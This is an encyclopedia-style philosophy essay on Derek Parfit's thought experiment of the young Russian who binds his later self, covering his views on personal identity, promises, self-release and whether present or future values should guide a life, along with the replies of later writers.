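# Parfit's Russian nobleman: whose standpoint judges a change of values

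## The case and the ideas needed to follow it

The Russian nobleman is a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). A young man expects his values to change as he grows older, dreads the change, and arranges matters so that his older self will find it hard to act on the new values. Philosophers discuss the case partly for what it implies about promises. It also raises the wider question of whose standpoint should judge a change in anyone's values, where a standpoint is the values and beliefs a person holds at a given time. Parfit told the story first in *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (1973), an essay on how personal identity bears on morality, and again in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he titled it "The Nineteenth Century Russian". The word "nobleman" comes from later writers.

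### The story

In several years a young Russian will inherit vast estates. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he takes two precautions. First, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. She can block a revocation, though she can't revoke the document on her own. Her veto offers little protection if she consents whenever he asks, so he also asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind and wants the document revoked. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man making the request is only a later self of the husband speaking to her now.

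Suppose she promises. His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document and declares that he releases her from the promise.

Parfit writes that the wife might think she seems to have obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband asks would betray the young man she married. He does not say what she does, though in the philosopher Simon Beck's retelling, *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), she refuses. Parfit also does not say why the husband's ideals faded, or whether the peasants already have the land by the time the husband wants it back. He does exclude one explanation, because the wife does not think that anything has clouded her husband's judgement, as craving clouds the judgement of a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he once asked a friend to keep from him. The case is best known for the puzzle of how a man of sound mind could fail to release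 his wife from a promise she made to him.

### What Parfit changed in 1984

The two tellings match almost word for word, with one substantive difference. In the 1973 essay, the young man wants his wife to regard the older man "only as his later self". *Reasons and Persons* changes this to "only as his corrupted later self".

In the earlier wording, the nobleman asks his wife to treat the change as a replacement. He obviously fears it, but he does not call the man who replaces him worse. In the later wording, he judges the change in advance. He cannot know what his older self will believe or why, yet "corrupted" covers the loss of his socialism whatever the cause. If his wife accepted the whole request, she would be agreeing, years ahead, to regard any change of mind about the land as corruption.

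The contrast between the two versions needs some care, though. The wife promises only to refuse her husband's later request. He also wants her to see his later self as corrupted, but she could keep her promise while privately thinking that he had grown wiser. The 1973 version is not neutral either. In both versions she thinks of him as "middle-aged and cynical", and a man who had reconsidered land reform would be unlikely to describe himself that way. Parfit's argument about the promise never uses the new word, "corrupted". It requires only that the older man be a different self, whether or not he is a worse one.

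### Connectedness and continuity

To explain how the same man could become "a different self", Parfit starts from the links between a person's mind at one time and at another. A memory is one such link. As an adult, Parfit remembered trying as a child to stay standing among the crashing waves of the Atlantic, and this memory connects him directly to that child. An intention is linked in the same way to the later act that fulfils it, and a belief, desire or character trait forms a link for as long as it lasts. *Psychological connectedness* consists of these direct links. It comes in degrees, since there can be several thousand links between two days of a life or only one. Parfit calls connectedness *strong* when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in nearly every actual life.

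Strong connectedness cannot be what makes someone the same person, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. But a woman may be strongly connected from each day to the next for twenty years and still have few direct connections to herself at the start of that time, even though she is the same person throughout.

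*Psychological continuity* closes the gap. It consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can hold between two times that few or no direct links join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains the point with a case that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid brought against John Locke, who had tied identity to memory. A boy of ten steals apples from a neighbour's orchard. At forty, now an officer, he captures an enemy standard and remembers the apples. At eighty, a retired general, he remembers the standard and has forgotten the apples. On Locke's view the general both is and is not the apple thief. On the amended view he simply is, because the general's memory reaches the officer and the officer's reaches the boy. (A full chain would need many more links than one memory at each step.)

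The young Russian and the middle-aged landowner he becomes are certainly continuous with each other. They are less closely connected than the young man was to himself the week before, but how much less is hard to say. Beck points out that a man who loses his socialism does not also lose his memories, his character traits and his other projects. If we simply count the links, the landowner might turn out to be quite closely connected to his younger self. But the young man gives special weight to his ideals, the desires that rest on his judgement of what is worth wanting, and declares that he survives only if they do. Parfit's definition of connectedness does not give ideals this special weight.

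### Reductionism, and the history of a nation

Parfit was a *reductionist* about persons. He held that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological relations like those just described, and not in any further fact, such as the presence of one particular soul. In 1973 he called this the Complex View and its rival the Simple View. *Reasons and Persons* illustrates the idea with a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded another just like it? If no rule or law settles the matter, and the members would give no answer, then there is no answer. Someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules already knows everything there is to know about the case. Parfit calls such a question "empty", and he thinks that questions about whether some future person will be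 me can be empty too.

Many philosophers resist this. Suikkanen notes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit himself briefly took up animalism in the 1990s before returning to a more refined form of his old view, which he was still defending in print in 2012. Animalists think that a person is a human animal and persists as that animal does, so for them the Russian is one person from birth to death, however his politics change. A reductionist of Parfit's kind can agree that there is one person but add that this settles less than it seems to.

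The addition rests on a comparison between a person and a nation, which Parfit took from David Hume. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and political system. Parfit thought that someone who knows exactly what changed and what did not has nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived. Historians divide the story into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England where that is useful, without supposing that these were different countries. Similarly, one can divide a life into an *earlier self* and a *later self* when the connections between two parts of it are weak. The phrases refer to periods of one person's life, not to separate beings. Parfit suggests that the wife may describe her husband more accurately by dividing his life in this way, just as a historian does better to treat the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union separately.

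The comparison has a limit in the Russian couple's case, which Parfit himself acknowledged. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that talk of successive selves suits only a life with some sharp discontinuity, and that where the connections weaken smoothly, one should speak directly of degrees instead. The Russian's ideals fade, and no event in the story marks the end of the young man as the revolution marked the end of the Russian Empire. A wife who speaks of two husbands therefore has to choose for herself where the first one stops.

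### Two uses of "later self"

The phrase is also ambiguous in a way that matters for the case. A convict whom the police catch decades after his crime might say, "It was only my past self." He may mean just that few psychological connections remain between him and the man who did it. Parfit calls this the *descriptive* use in a note to the 1973 essay. Or the convict may be suggesting that he no longer deserves the punishment because the connections are so weak. This is the *evaluative* use, which gives the weakness moral significance. Parfit kept to the descriptive use in discussing punishment because he was asking whether weak connections reduce what someone deserves, and the evaluative use presupposes that they do.

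By the time Parfit reaches the Russian nobleman, he is using talk of selves to evaluate as well as to describe, a change he acknowledges in another note. He defends keeping both uses because no sharp line separates them, with pure description at one end of a spectrum.

Parfit's short paper *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"* (1971) describes a man who despises a certain kind of behaviour. He would be appalled to have behaved that way recently, but he doesn't regret having done so long ago, because the person who did it now seems a stranger to him. Parfit calls this attitude nonidentification. He compares the man to a Swede who takes pride in his country's peaceful record and is not troubled by the wars of Karl XII, though a recent war of aggression would trouble him. Parfit thinks that weak connections to the past can justify the attitude in both cases. But a person can't acquire it just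 by claiming it, and someone who says "that was only my past self" while still feeling intense remorse has misled his listeners.

The wife might tell her husband that he is only the later self of the man she married. If she means this descriptively, he can agree and still ask for the land. If she means that he therefore has no power to release her from her promise, she is making a moral claim, which a list of his memories and habits cannot establish without further argument. Calling him corrupted is a third claim, and it needs its own support because a big change can be good. One of Parfit's examples of a great discontinuity in a life is the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis.

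### Betrayal, corruption, growth, and who is to judge

Parfit uses "betrayal", "disloyalty" and "corrupted" without defining them. *Betrayal* is breaking faith with someone to whom one is committed. *Corruption* is a change that makes a person's values or judgement worse, and *growth* is a change that makes them better. Judgement can worsen even when values stay the same. For example, a landowner might care about the peasants as much as ever but come to believe every flattering report his steward brings him.

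A change of values can involve betrayal whether it is growth or corruption, because betrayal is something a person does to someone, while growth and corruption happen to a person's own mind. A monk may leave his order for better reasons than he had for joining it and still have betrayed the brothers who relied on him. In Parfit's telling, the wife would betray the young man by giving her consent. Accusing the husband of betraying the youth he used to be takes a further step.

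Calling a change corruption or growth requires a standard of better and worse, and weak connectedness does not supply one. Parfit imagines hypnosis that would rid him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his later self, but he would count the change as a gain. He also imagines that only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give his life meaning, and that he is about to merge with a Conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, a prospect he thinks might be nearly as bad as death. Whether each change is a gain or a loss depends on how the person about to change values the new features. That person's standpoint may be the natural one for deciding what he should hope or fear for himself. It is also the young Russian's standpoint,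 but it is not the only one.

The young man knows what he values, but he judges before he knows what will later change his mind. The older man has lived through the change, but he is asking for the return of vast estates, which would give anyone a motive to find his youthful socialism naive. The wife has known him at both ages, though she has also changed. Beck puts about twenty years between the promise and the request, and observes that those years will have weakened her connections to the younger self who made the promise. Parfit does not say what she thinks should happen to the land.

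The change can also be judged by an outsider, which is the position people are in when they have to make decisions for someone else. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks what should guide those who choose for a person with dementia who has lost hold of things that used to matter to her: her former values or her present perspective. No illness has damaged the Russian's grasp of anything, but an outsider judging him faces the same choice between a former outlook and a present one, and brings a third outlook of their own. A socialist and a landowner may well disagree, for example, about which label the middle-aged man has earned.

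## Whether the older man can release his wife from her promise

The wife can put off deciding whether her husband has grown wiser or worse. She promised to refuse him, and he now says that he releases her. If he can release her, she is free to sign the revocation but doesn't have to. If he can't, she is still obliged to refuse, whatever she now thinks about land reform. Parfit argues that she could reasonably believe he can't.

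### Parfit's argument

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The young man asked his wife to promise that she would refuse any later request to revoke the document, and she promised.
2. Only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.
3. A person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever the promises were about.
4. The husband is of sound mind when he tells his wife that he releases her.
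5. So if he is the one to whom she is committed, she is free.
6. She can therefore regard the promise as still binding only if she believes that, in some sense, she made it to someone other than him.
7. There is such a sense. She made the promise to a young socialist who regarded his ideals as essential to him, and when the ideals went, a later self replaced him.
8. The self who could release her would cease to exist in trying to do so. So nobody can ever release her.

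The argument depends heavily on step 3. In 1984 Parfit supported it with the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. Later he tells them to disregard that order and retreat. The troops should retreat, because the general's first order could not take away his power to give the second. Parfit thinks that promises work the same way. The young man therefore gains nothing just by making his wife promise to ignore his later requests, because if he is still the person she promised, he can take back that instruction too.

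Some promises do seem to remain binding even when the person who asked for them begs for release. Odysseus's crew should leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sing, and the smoker's friend should keep hold of the cigarettes. But step 3 covers only people of sound mind, and the husband is one of them, so his wife can't appeal to these cases.

To explain how the older man might be unable to release his wife from her promise, Parfit compares her to someone who promised a man, now dead, to help his children. The promise still binds, but the only person who could have cancelled it is gone. Marcus Singer, a philosopher who believed that anyone owed a duty has the power to waive it, treated the dead in much the same way. According to Schaab's *Binding Oneself*, Singer thought that the dead man has lost only the opportunity to use this power. The wife would be in the same position, except that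 her husband is alive and remembers asking for the promise. Parfit allows for this difference, saying that some events within a life are like death in some ways but not in all.

The last step claims too much. Suppose that a month after signing, while still a socialist, the young man learns that the gift will leave the peasants with ruinous debts. He asks his wife to revoke the document so that he can find a better way to give them the land. The self who received the promise still exists, so surely he can release her. So Parfit has shown at most that nobody can release her once her husband has lost his ideals.

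The argument also concerns what the wife would have to believe, and it doesn't prove that she is right. Parfit claims only that reductionism makes beliefs like hers more plausible, and he explicitly says that it doesn't entail them. Beck takes him to be commending her refusal, which is a stronger reading than the text supports. Pettigrew (2025), in *Treating points of view*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument and proposes restating the rules of promising so that they apply to persons at particular times. But Pettigrew declines to base the proposal on the Russian's case, because intuitions about it are "fragile".

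### Inventing a new self to escape an obligation

If no rule fixes where one self ends and the next begins, people could announce a new self whenever an obligation became tiresome. Parfit imagines a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. Others can answer "It was you", and they would have the stronger case. Parfit agrees that we can choose when to speak of a new self, much as historians choose when to end the Middle Ages. But the choice can be insincere, and others can know this. When it is sincere, it expresses beliefs that the speaker did not choose. In a note to the 1973 essay, the wife asks herself in middle age whether she loves her husband, and the question baffles her. Then she realises that the person she loves is her husband's earlier self.

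This deals with the bank robber but helps less with the Russian couple, who may both be sincere. The husband may feel that he is the same man who asked for the promise and that he has learned better. His wife's love for the young man explains why she feels bound, but it doesn't show that she is. A father may miss the girl his daughter was at twelve, and may once have promised that girl never to sell her pony. If the grown woman tells him to sell it, he can. Parfit (1971) noted that a refusal to identify someone with an earlier self can come in degrees and can hold for only some emotions. So the wife might mourn the young man and still accept her husband's word about the promise.

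The Russian differs from the daughter because he announced in advance that losing his ideals would be the end of him. It isn't obvious that he was in a position to announce this. Given step 3, he can't remove his later power to release his wife by adding a clause to the promise. If "that man won't be me" has the same effect as "ignore what I tell you later", it looks like the general's order in different words. Parfit has to say that the change itself, and not the announcement, makes the older man a different self. But then the size of the change matters, and the young man can't settle that beforehand.

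### The asymmetry between making and receiving a promise

Either party to a promise can change. In 1973 Parfit thought that reductionism gave some support to the view that a promise does not bind a later self of the person who made it, and he mentioned that some people already believe only short-term promises carry moral weight. By 1984 he had separated the claim that reductionism frees everyone from all past commitments, which he found only defensible, from the claim that weaker connections between earlier and later selves make a commitment weaker, which he found plausible.

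Someone who receives a promise can guard against changes in himself by asking the promiser to say "I shall help you, and all your later selves". Nobody doubts that one can promise a friend to help other people, such as the friend's children, so it should also be possible to promise to help the friend's later selves. The maker of a promise has no wording that works as well. If he says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", one can fairly reply that he can't bind his later selves, just as he can't make promises for his brother.

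The young Russian asks his wife for a promise to his present self alone, to be kept even if his later self objects. Parfit thinks that such a promise may be especially binding when its recipient changes faster than its maker, because the maker then owes something to a person who can no longer release her. But the young man also wants to give up the land permanently, and so to decide for the landowner he will become. Parfit's asymmetry lets him fix who receives his wife's promise, but it gives him no comparable way to commit that landowner.

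### Beck's objections

Beck's main objection comes from this gap. He grants, for the sake of argument, that only the self who received a promise can release its maker, and that nobody can bind another self by promising. Parfit uses the first rule to hold the wife to her promise. But the middle-aged man then loses his estates because of what the young man did, which Beck thinks breaks the second rule. The young man was entitled to sign away only what his own self would inherit, and if he had signed away only that, the question of revoking would never have arisen. Parfit must either find a relevant difference between the rules or accept a new concept of promising, on which people can bind others.

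One reply is that the young man never promised anyone the land. His wife made the promise, and the estates would be given away by a legal deed, which doesn't work by binding anyone's will. A woman who gives her house to a charity makes no promise on her children's behalf, but they still won't inherit the house. So Beck is too quick to write that the young man tries to sign away the inheritance "by his promise".

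The objection arises again, however, over property. When the young man signs the deed, he doesn't own the estates and won't for several years. Nobody can give away what will belong to someone else. If the later self is different enough from the young man that he can't release the wife from her promise, perhaps the land is his to keep. The law avoids this difficulty by treating the Russian as one owner throughout. Parfit could do the same, since he says only that we apply *some* of our principles to one self in the series. He could hold that persons own land while selves receive promises. But he gives no reason for this division, which favours the young man on both questions.

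Parfit's 1973 essay suggests another answer. He writes that it perhaps makes sense to think that people inherit their parents' commitments, in which case later selves could inherit commitments from earlier ones. The landowner would take over the young man's gift as an heir takes over a mortgage. But an heir can also forgive a debt that somebody owed to his father. If the landowner inherits the young man's commitments, there is no obvious reason why he wouldn't also inherit his power to release people from their promises, and he could then free his wife. If nothing passes from one self to the next, he can't free her, but it becomes doubtful that the young man's gift of the land binds him. Parfit therefore needs the landowner to inherit the young man's commitments but not his power to release people from promises.

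Beck then argues that if twenty years have made the husband a new self, they have probably made the wife one too. Parfit could remember very little of his own life twenty years before he wrote *Reasons and Persons*, and he thought that connections generally weaken over such a period. If the wife is a new self, her earlier self's promise no longer binds her, even though her husband has no power to release her. Parfit can reply that he imagined a wife who changes much less than her husband, and Beck admits that her ideals have not changed comparably. But this reply works only if losing one set of ideals counts for more than losing twenty years of ordinary memories and habits, and Parfit's definition of connectedness gives ideals no such priority.

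Beck also considers the more realistic possibility that neither spouse is a wholly new person. The wife still has some connections to the woman who promised, so she keeps some obligation. The husband also has some connections to his youth, so he keeps some entitlement to release her. Beck says she made her promise to her young husband, not just to the socialist aspect of him. He says it is "anybody's guess" whether the remaining obligation and entitlement cancel out.

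A partial obligation can be understood in a fairly ordinary way, as one that requires the same conduct as a strong obligation but takes less to outweigh. The philosopher Daniel Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, can make no practical sense of saying that someone who promised to keep a secret, and has since changed, is now obliged only to a certain degree not to tell. But it could mean that he must still keep silent, though a weaker reason would now justify telling. Similarly, if the husband's release has partly worked, the wife should still refuse him unless there is some reason not to, and that reason needn't be strong. She would have to start asking how badly the peasants need the land and what he wants it for. Parfit's numbered argument, which ends with a promise that nobody can cancel, would no longer be enough to settle what she should do.

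Beck's last objection concerns the marriage, which he takes to rest on a promise. If the wife is a new self, she never made the vows, so she isn't the Russian's wife and can't consent to a revocation, because the document lets only his wife do so. If she hasn't changed, she is the young man's widow, since marriage vows end with the death of a spouse and Parfit compares the loss of the young man to a death. Again she can't consent. Couples could solve the second problem by making their vows to each other "and all their future selves", but no wording would bind the later selves of the person making the vows.

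If nobody now counts as the young man's wife, nobody can revoke the document, and the peasants get the land, as he wanted. In any case, "wife" in a legal document presumably means the woman he is legally married to, and a legal marriage doesn't end when two people stop resembling their younger selves. Gheaus, in *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, also leaves open whether marriage vows are promises, attempts to promise or statements of intention. Beck's objection is stronger as a challenge to Parfit's consistency. Parfit says that the young man's disappearance is like death in some ways, and he uses this likeness to argue that the husband can't release his wife from her promise. He needs to explain why it doesn't also end the couple's obligations to each other as husband and wife.

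### Promises between persons

Beck concludes that people who accepted Parfit's view could no longer sincerely make long-term promises. Palmer reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people ask for promises because they expect minds to change. A promise that held at full strength only while its maker stayed the same would be unnecessary, because the maker would be willing to act then anyway.

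Palmer describes a penniless artist who is about to throw himself off a bridge. A wealthy investor stops him and offers to make his career. In return, he asks only that the artist promise to help him if he ever needs it. The artist becomes rich and celebrated, but the investor is ruined by his own employees. Years later, living on the streets, the investor meets the artist in a park and reminds him of the promise. Palmer expects everyone to find it repugnant if the artist refuses to help. Yet Parfit's view seems to give the artist two excuses, since both men have changed almost beyond recognition.

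The excuse that the investor has changed is weak. A promise of help in hard times surely extends to his later selves, whether or not anyone said so, and Parfit's inclusive wording captures this. The change in the artist is the real difficulty, because Parfit has no equally good wording for the person who makes a promise. Parfit could say that the promise has only become weaker and that gratitude makes up the difference, but that seems to miss that the artist should pay because he gave his word.

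Palmer finds reductionism largely convincing as an account of what persons are, but he claims that, for practical purposes, commitments have to hold between persons and not between selves. He considers his view close to that of Christine Korsgaard, who argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same person over time. If Palmer is right, the husband is the man who received the promise, and he can release his wife. Palmer concedes that many people would feel that revoking the document betrays her earlier commitment. He suggests that other moral obligations, such as the obligation to look after someone's welfare, can explain most of the reactions that seem to favour Parfit. It is hard to see how concern for welfare would explain this one, since it might lead the wife to give her husband the estates.

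An obligation to the peasants would fit better, and it suggests what the young man should have done. By having his wife promise him, he left the power to release her with his older self, whom he did not trust. He could have had her promise the peasants instead. Only they could then have released her, and his later change of heart would not have affected the promise, even if it had made him a different self.

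### Promises to oneself

In this respect the Russian's plan resembles a promise to oneself, which philosophers have long found suspicious. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes Singer's modern version of the puzzle. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right, and can release the first person by giving it up. But nobody can release himself from an obligation. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself, and that people who "promise themselves" something are only expressing a firm resolution.

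Ethicists usually respond that duties to oneself exist but can't be waived. Kant's followers, for instance, distinguish duties that resemble contracts from duties of respect, which nobody can cancel. This distinction doesn't help much with promises, which normally can be waived. Others accept that people can release themselves but deny that this makes the duty empty. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that self-release is possible. Connie Rosati argues that someone who promised a lenient friend is bound until the friend lets her off, so someone who promised herself is bound until she lets herself off. Schaab discusses a case of Muñoz's in which a man has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that the friend will excuse him if he asks. Schaab thinks the man had better go to the airport as long as he hasn't asked.

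Self-release still seems very easy. Schaab replies that it can take more than a change of mood, and draws on Yuliya Kanygina's comparison of two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug: a medical student who is showing off, and a leading scientist who has thought carefully about the risk and decided that a possible breakthrough is worth it. Kanygina holds that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself, because only she acts on commitments that she endorses on reflection. New information can matter too. Someone who promised himself to save up for a laptop, and then gets a pay rise that covers it, seems able to drop the promise without cheating.

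These accounts concern duties that people owe to themselves, but they suggest a middle position for the wife. Because her husband stands to gain vast estates by releasing her, she might require more than a sound mind and treat the release as valid only if he has reflected seriously on what he is giving up. A husband who has spent years thinking about land reform could then release her, but an equally sane husband who suddenly wants a bigger income could not.

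Schaab's own account goes further by allowing that a person can owe something to himself *as* a philosopher, say, or as an athlete, and can then release himself only for motives that belong to that role. A philosopher can't excuse himself from finishing a paper because he would like to play video games. Similarly, one might say that the wife owes her refusal to her husband as a socialist. He could then release her because of the discovery about the peasants' debts, but not because he wished to keep the land. This would give Parfit most of what he wanted without claiming that the younger man has ceased to exist. But it would mean giving up step 3, because the terms on which the wife gave her promise would limit the reasons for which her husband could waive it.

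### The later self's right to an open present

The young man may himself have wronged the older man by tying up the land. Paul Schofield thinks that people owe it to themselves not to hamstring their own later choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Russian as an example of someone who does so. In Schofield's view, the demand comes from a perspective that the person will occupy only later. He can't waive it now because he can't yet speak from that perspective, so Schofield avoids the problem of self-release.

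Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, similarly argues that a person's future self has a "right to an open present". When that self exists, she should be able to act on her own principles, whatever they turn out to be. This extends Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off key options before the child is old enough to choose. Feinberg refused to extend the right in this way because he thought that an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over her probable future good. Viganò replies that a future self, like a child, can't defend her interests against the person who is deciding for her. Viganò also argues that it makes no difference that the future self doesn't exist yet. Injecting someone with a virus that will lie dormant and kill him in fifteen years already violates his later self's right to life.

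The right requires the present self to protect only the conditions that a person needs to pursue any principles at all, such as health, an adequate education, an income and basic liberties. She doesn't have to keep every option open, since she is equally entitled to live by her own principles. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport as long as she also gets enough schooling to do something else later. Weightier moral considerations can override even these requirements.

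Viganò's list does not include vast estates. A landowner who gave up his land but kept a modest income, his education and his health could still live as a conservative, argue against land reform and vote conservative if he had a vote. So the young man may not have violated the right, unless the gift would leave his later self destitute. Viganò also holds that a later self whose core principles have changed may abandon the earlier self's plans, and that continuing them would be inauthentic. This entitles the husband to stop working for the socialist cause. It less clearly entitles him to the land, because the power covers a person's own plans and commitments, and it was his wife who made the promise.

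This kind of duty may also not escape the paradox of self-release as neatly as its defenders suppose. Schaab points out that the later self can speak for himself only after the earlier action is over. If the landowner then said that he didn't mind losing the estates, his consent would come too late to affect whether the young man was permitted to sign. Even if he would have consented earlier, that isn't consent, just as someone who would have let a visitor in if asked hasn't thereby given permission to enter. So in practice nobody can waive the duty, though its defenders wanted to explain how a duty to oneself could be waivable and still bind.

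Pettigrew is more cautious and speaks of moral demands that may fall short of duties. Pettigrew's examples of how people may treat themselves wrongly include saddling a future self with burdensome contracts or unwelcome promises, and destroying projects they once valued deeply and made great sacrifices for. The first could apply to the young Russian when he signs the document, and the second to the older man if he gets it revoked.

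### The same promise with the politics reversed

Suppose a young landowner is a convinced conservative who fears that his convictions will weaken. He signs a document that will keep the estates in his family and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever wants to give the land to the peasants. He tells her that his principles are essential to him and that if he later becomes a reformer, that man will not be him. Then he lives through a famine, sees how his tenants live, and in middle age asks her to let him give them the land.

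Parfit's argument applies equally to this couple. The husband is of sound mind, he has lost the ideals he called essential, and the young man to whom his wife made the promise is no longer there to release her. Yet some readers who wanted the socialist's wife to refuse will want this wife to agree, which may be part of why intuitions about the case are fragile. If the argument is sound, both wives are obliged to refuse, even though this wife's obligation is to a young man whose views about the land were arguably worse than those of the husband now asking her to sign.

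## Why each self must judge by the values it holds now

Parfit's argument about the promise doesn't address which outlook on the land is better. The husband has to decide this both when he signs the document and when he wants to revoke it, and each time he needs some set of values to judge by. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that a rational person has to give priority to the ideals he accepts now. He rejects, where ideals are concerned, the natural view that a sensible man thinks about his life as a whole and gives what he will value at fifty as much weight as what he values at twenty-five.

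The proposal is a case of *temporal neutrality*, the rule that a desire or value has the same weight no matter when someone has it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's feelings a year from now should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could forecast both equally well. People follow this rule when they sit through an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid something worse later. Temporal neutrality is also part of what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. According to Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection*, this theory makes it important whose life is at stake but counts every part of that life equally. Parfit contrasts it with the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons come from what he wants and values when he acts.

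### Desires a person no longer has

Parfit begins with the past, where temporal neutrality is hardest to accept. Suppose that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. If timing makes no difference, he should care about getting what he used to want, as well as what he wants now and will want later. Some past desires no longer count because they were conditional. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to swim only if he still feels like it by then. But many desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her chances of achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, even though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last.

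Parfit then imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should be one of the people who save it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If both the strength and the duration of a desire count, his old desires may outweigh everything he wants now or will want later. On a neutral calculation, it could then be irrational for him to stop paying.

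A defender of neutrality can reply that he must have changed his mind about Venice, and that anyone may ignore a desire he lost by changing his mind. This is plausible for ideals, since someone who gives up the judgement behind an ideal no longer has a reason to act on it. But people also lose desires without revising any judgement. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost interest. He did lose interest, but he never decided that poetry mattered less than he had thought. Nobody can care strongly about every worthy thing, and he had come to care more about other things. Neutrality would still give him a strong reason to write poems, even though he no longer had any desire to write them.

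If the defender says that past desires don't count because they are past, he admits that timing matters. He then needs a new explanation of why people must give full weight to desires they don't have yet.

Parfit writes that the young Russian's ideals "fade", which could describe either kind of loss. The landowner might still think that the peasants ought to have the land but now care more about other things, as happened to Parfit with poetry. Or he might have changed his mind about the ideal and now think that giving them the land would be a mistake.

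The distinction also explains why people respect the wishes of the dead. Someone who dies wanting Venice to survive never decided that it wasn't worth saving. So it matters whether the loss of the young man's ideals resembles a death. If the landowner is the same man and has changed his mind, he can treat his youthful socialism as an opinion he has corrected. But if he is only the young man's successor, the young man never changed his mind, and his wish still counts, just as a dead man's would.

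Franklin-Hall uses the case of Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives in a care home, to refine the idea of changing one's mind. Mr Amato walks around the common areas half undressed and doesn't mind, though he used to think privacy and propriety were essential to living with dignity. Some philosophers think these values can no longer affect his interests because he can't care about them now. Others think his former values count only once he has lost the capacities that give his present outlook its authority, such as the capacity to care about anything. Franklin-Hall instead takes each value separately and asks whether Mr Amato can still understand what he valued and why. If he can but no longer holds the value, he has revised it. If he can't, his former value remains his last authentic verdict on the matter.

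The landowner can presumably still explain what he believed at twenty-five, so on this test he has revised his socialism, and it no longer affects what is good for him. But the test concerns a person's own good, which wasn't the young man's reason for giving the land away.

### Nagel's young man

The young Russian's difficulty lies in the future. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel described a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel allowed him two responses. He may be so convinced that his later values are worthless that he refuses to give them any weight now. Or he may treat his values at both ages as preferences and follow a higher principle of living however he chooses. He will then have to take his risks with some care, so that he can still become respectable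 when he wants to.

Future values are harder to treat as preferences than future tastes are. Someone who likes coffee now but expects to prefer tea at sixty can plan to have tea in the house without feeling disloyal to his present taste. But a man who thinks that a life devoted to status is wasted can't regard his future wish for status in this way while he still thinks so.

Parfit points out that the Self-interest Theory requires him to treat all his values as preferences. Before signing a petition or supporting a political movement, he would have to consider whether doing so might embarrass the more conservative man he might become in middle age, or restrict that man's opportunities. He could still sign if an impartial calculation favoured it. He could give the older man's values less weight because he might never come to hold them, but not because he finds them contemptible. A young Russian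 who followed this advice would have to count the landowner's attachment to his estates on equal terms with his own belief that the peasants should have them.

### Why a person can't give equal weight to values he rejects

Parfit's argument against being neutral between present and future ideals assumes that ideals, unlike mere preferences, can be more or less justified. Someone who holds an ideal therefore thinks it better justified than the ideals he rejects. If he expects to hold contrary ideals later, being neutral would require him to give what he thinks worthless the same weight as what he thinks justified. Parfit calls this clearly irrational and says it may even be logically impossible.

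Parfit supports the argument by comparing values to beliefs. Nobody can honestly say "The land belongs to the peasants, but I don't now believe that it does", even though both halves could be true. But someone can honestly say "The land belongs to the peasants, but I used not to believe it, and I may stop believing it one day." A person's present beliefs are his view of how things are, but he can report his past and future beliefs as facts about himself without agreeing with them. Parfit thinks the point is especially clear for moral beliefs, and clearest if moral beliefs can be straightforwardly true. The young Russian's socialism fits the comparison better than Nagel's example of a taste for risk, because it concerns what should happen to other people.

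It may seem odd to describe the young man as favouring the present, since he thinks the peasants should have the land and will still have the same claim to it in twenty years, whatever he thinks by then. Nagel concluded that such a person's reasons are timeless. Parfit agrees that the young man is trying to act on values that are valid at all times, but replies that the best he can do is to act on the values he *now* believes to be valid, which is also the best the landowner can do when he is older.

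Someone can believe that a bridge is safe and still take another route because he admits a small chance that he is wrong. Similarly, the young man can be a socialist and still worry that the gift will do the peasants little good. If he worries enough, he should find out more before he signs. The landowner's opinion then has some influence, but only because the young man already has doubts.

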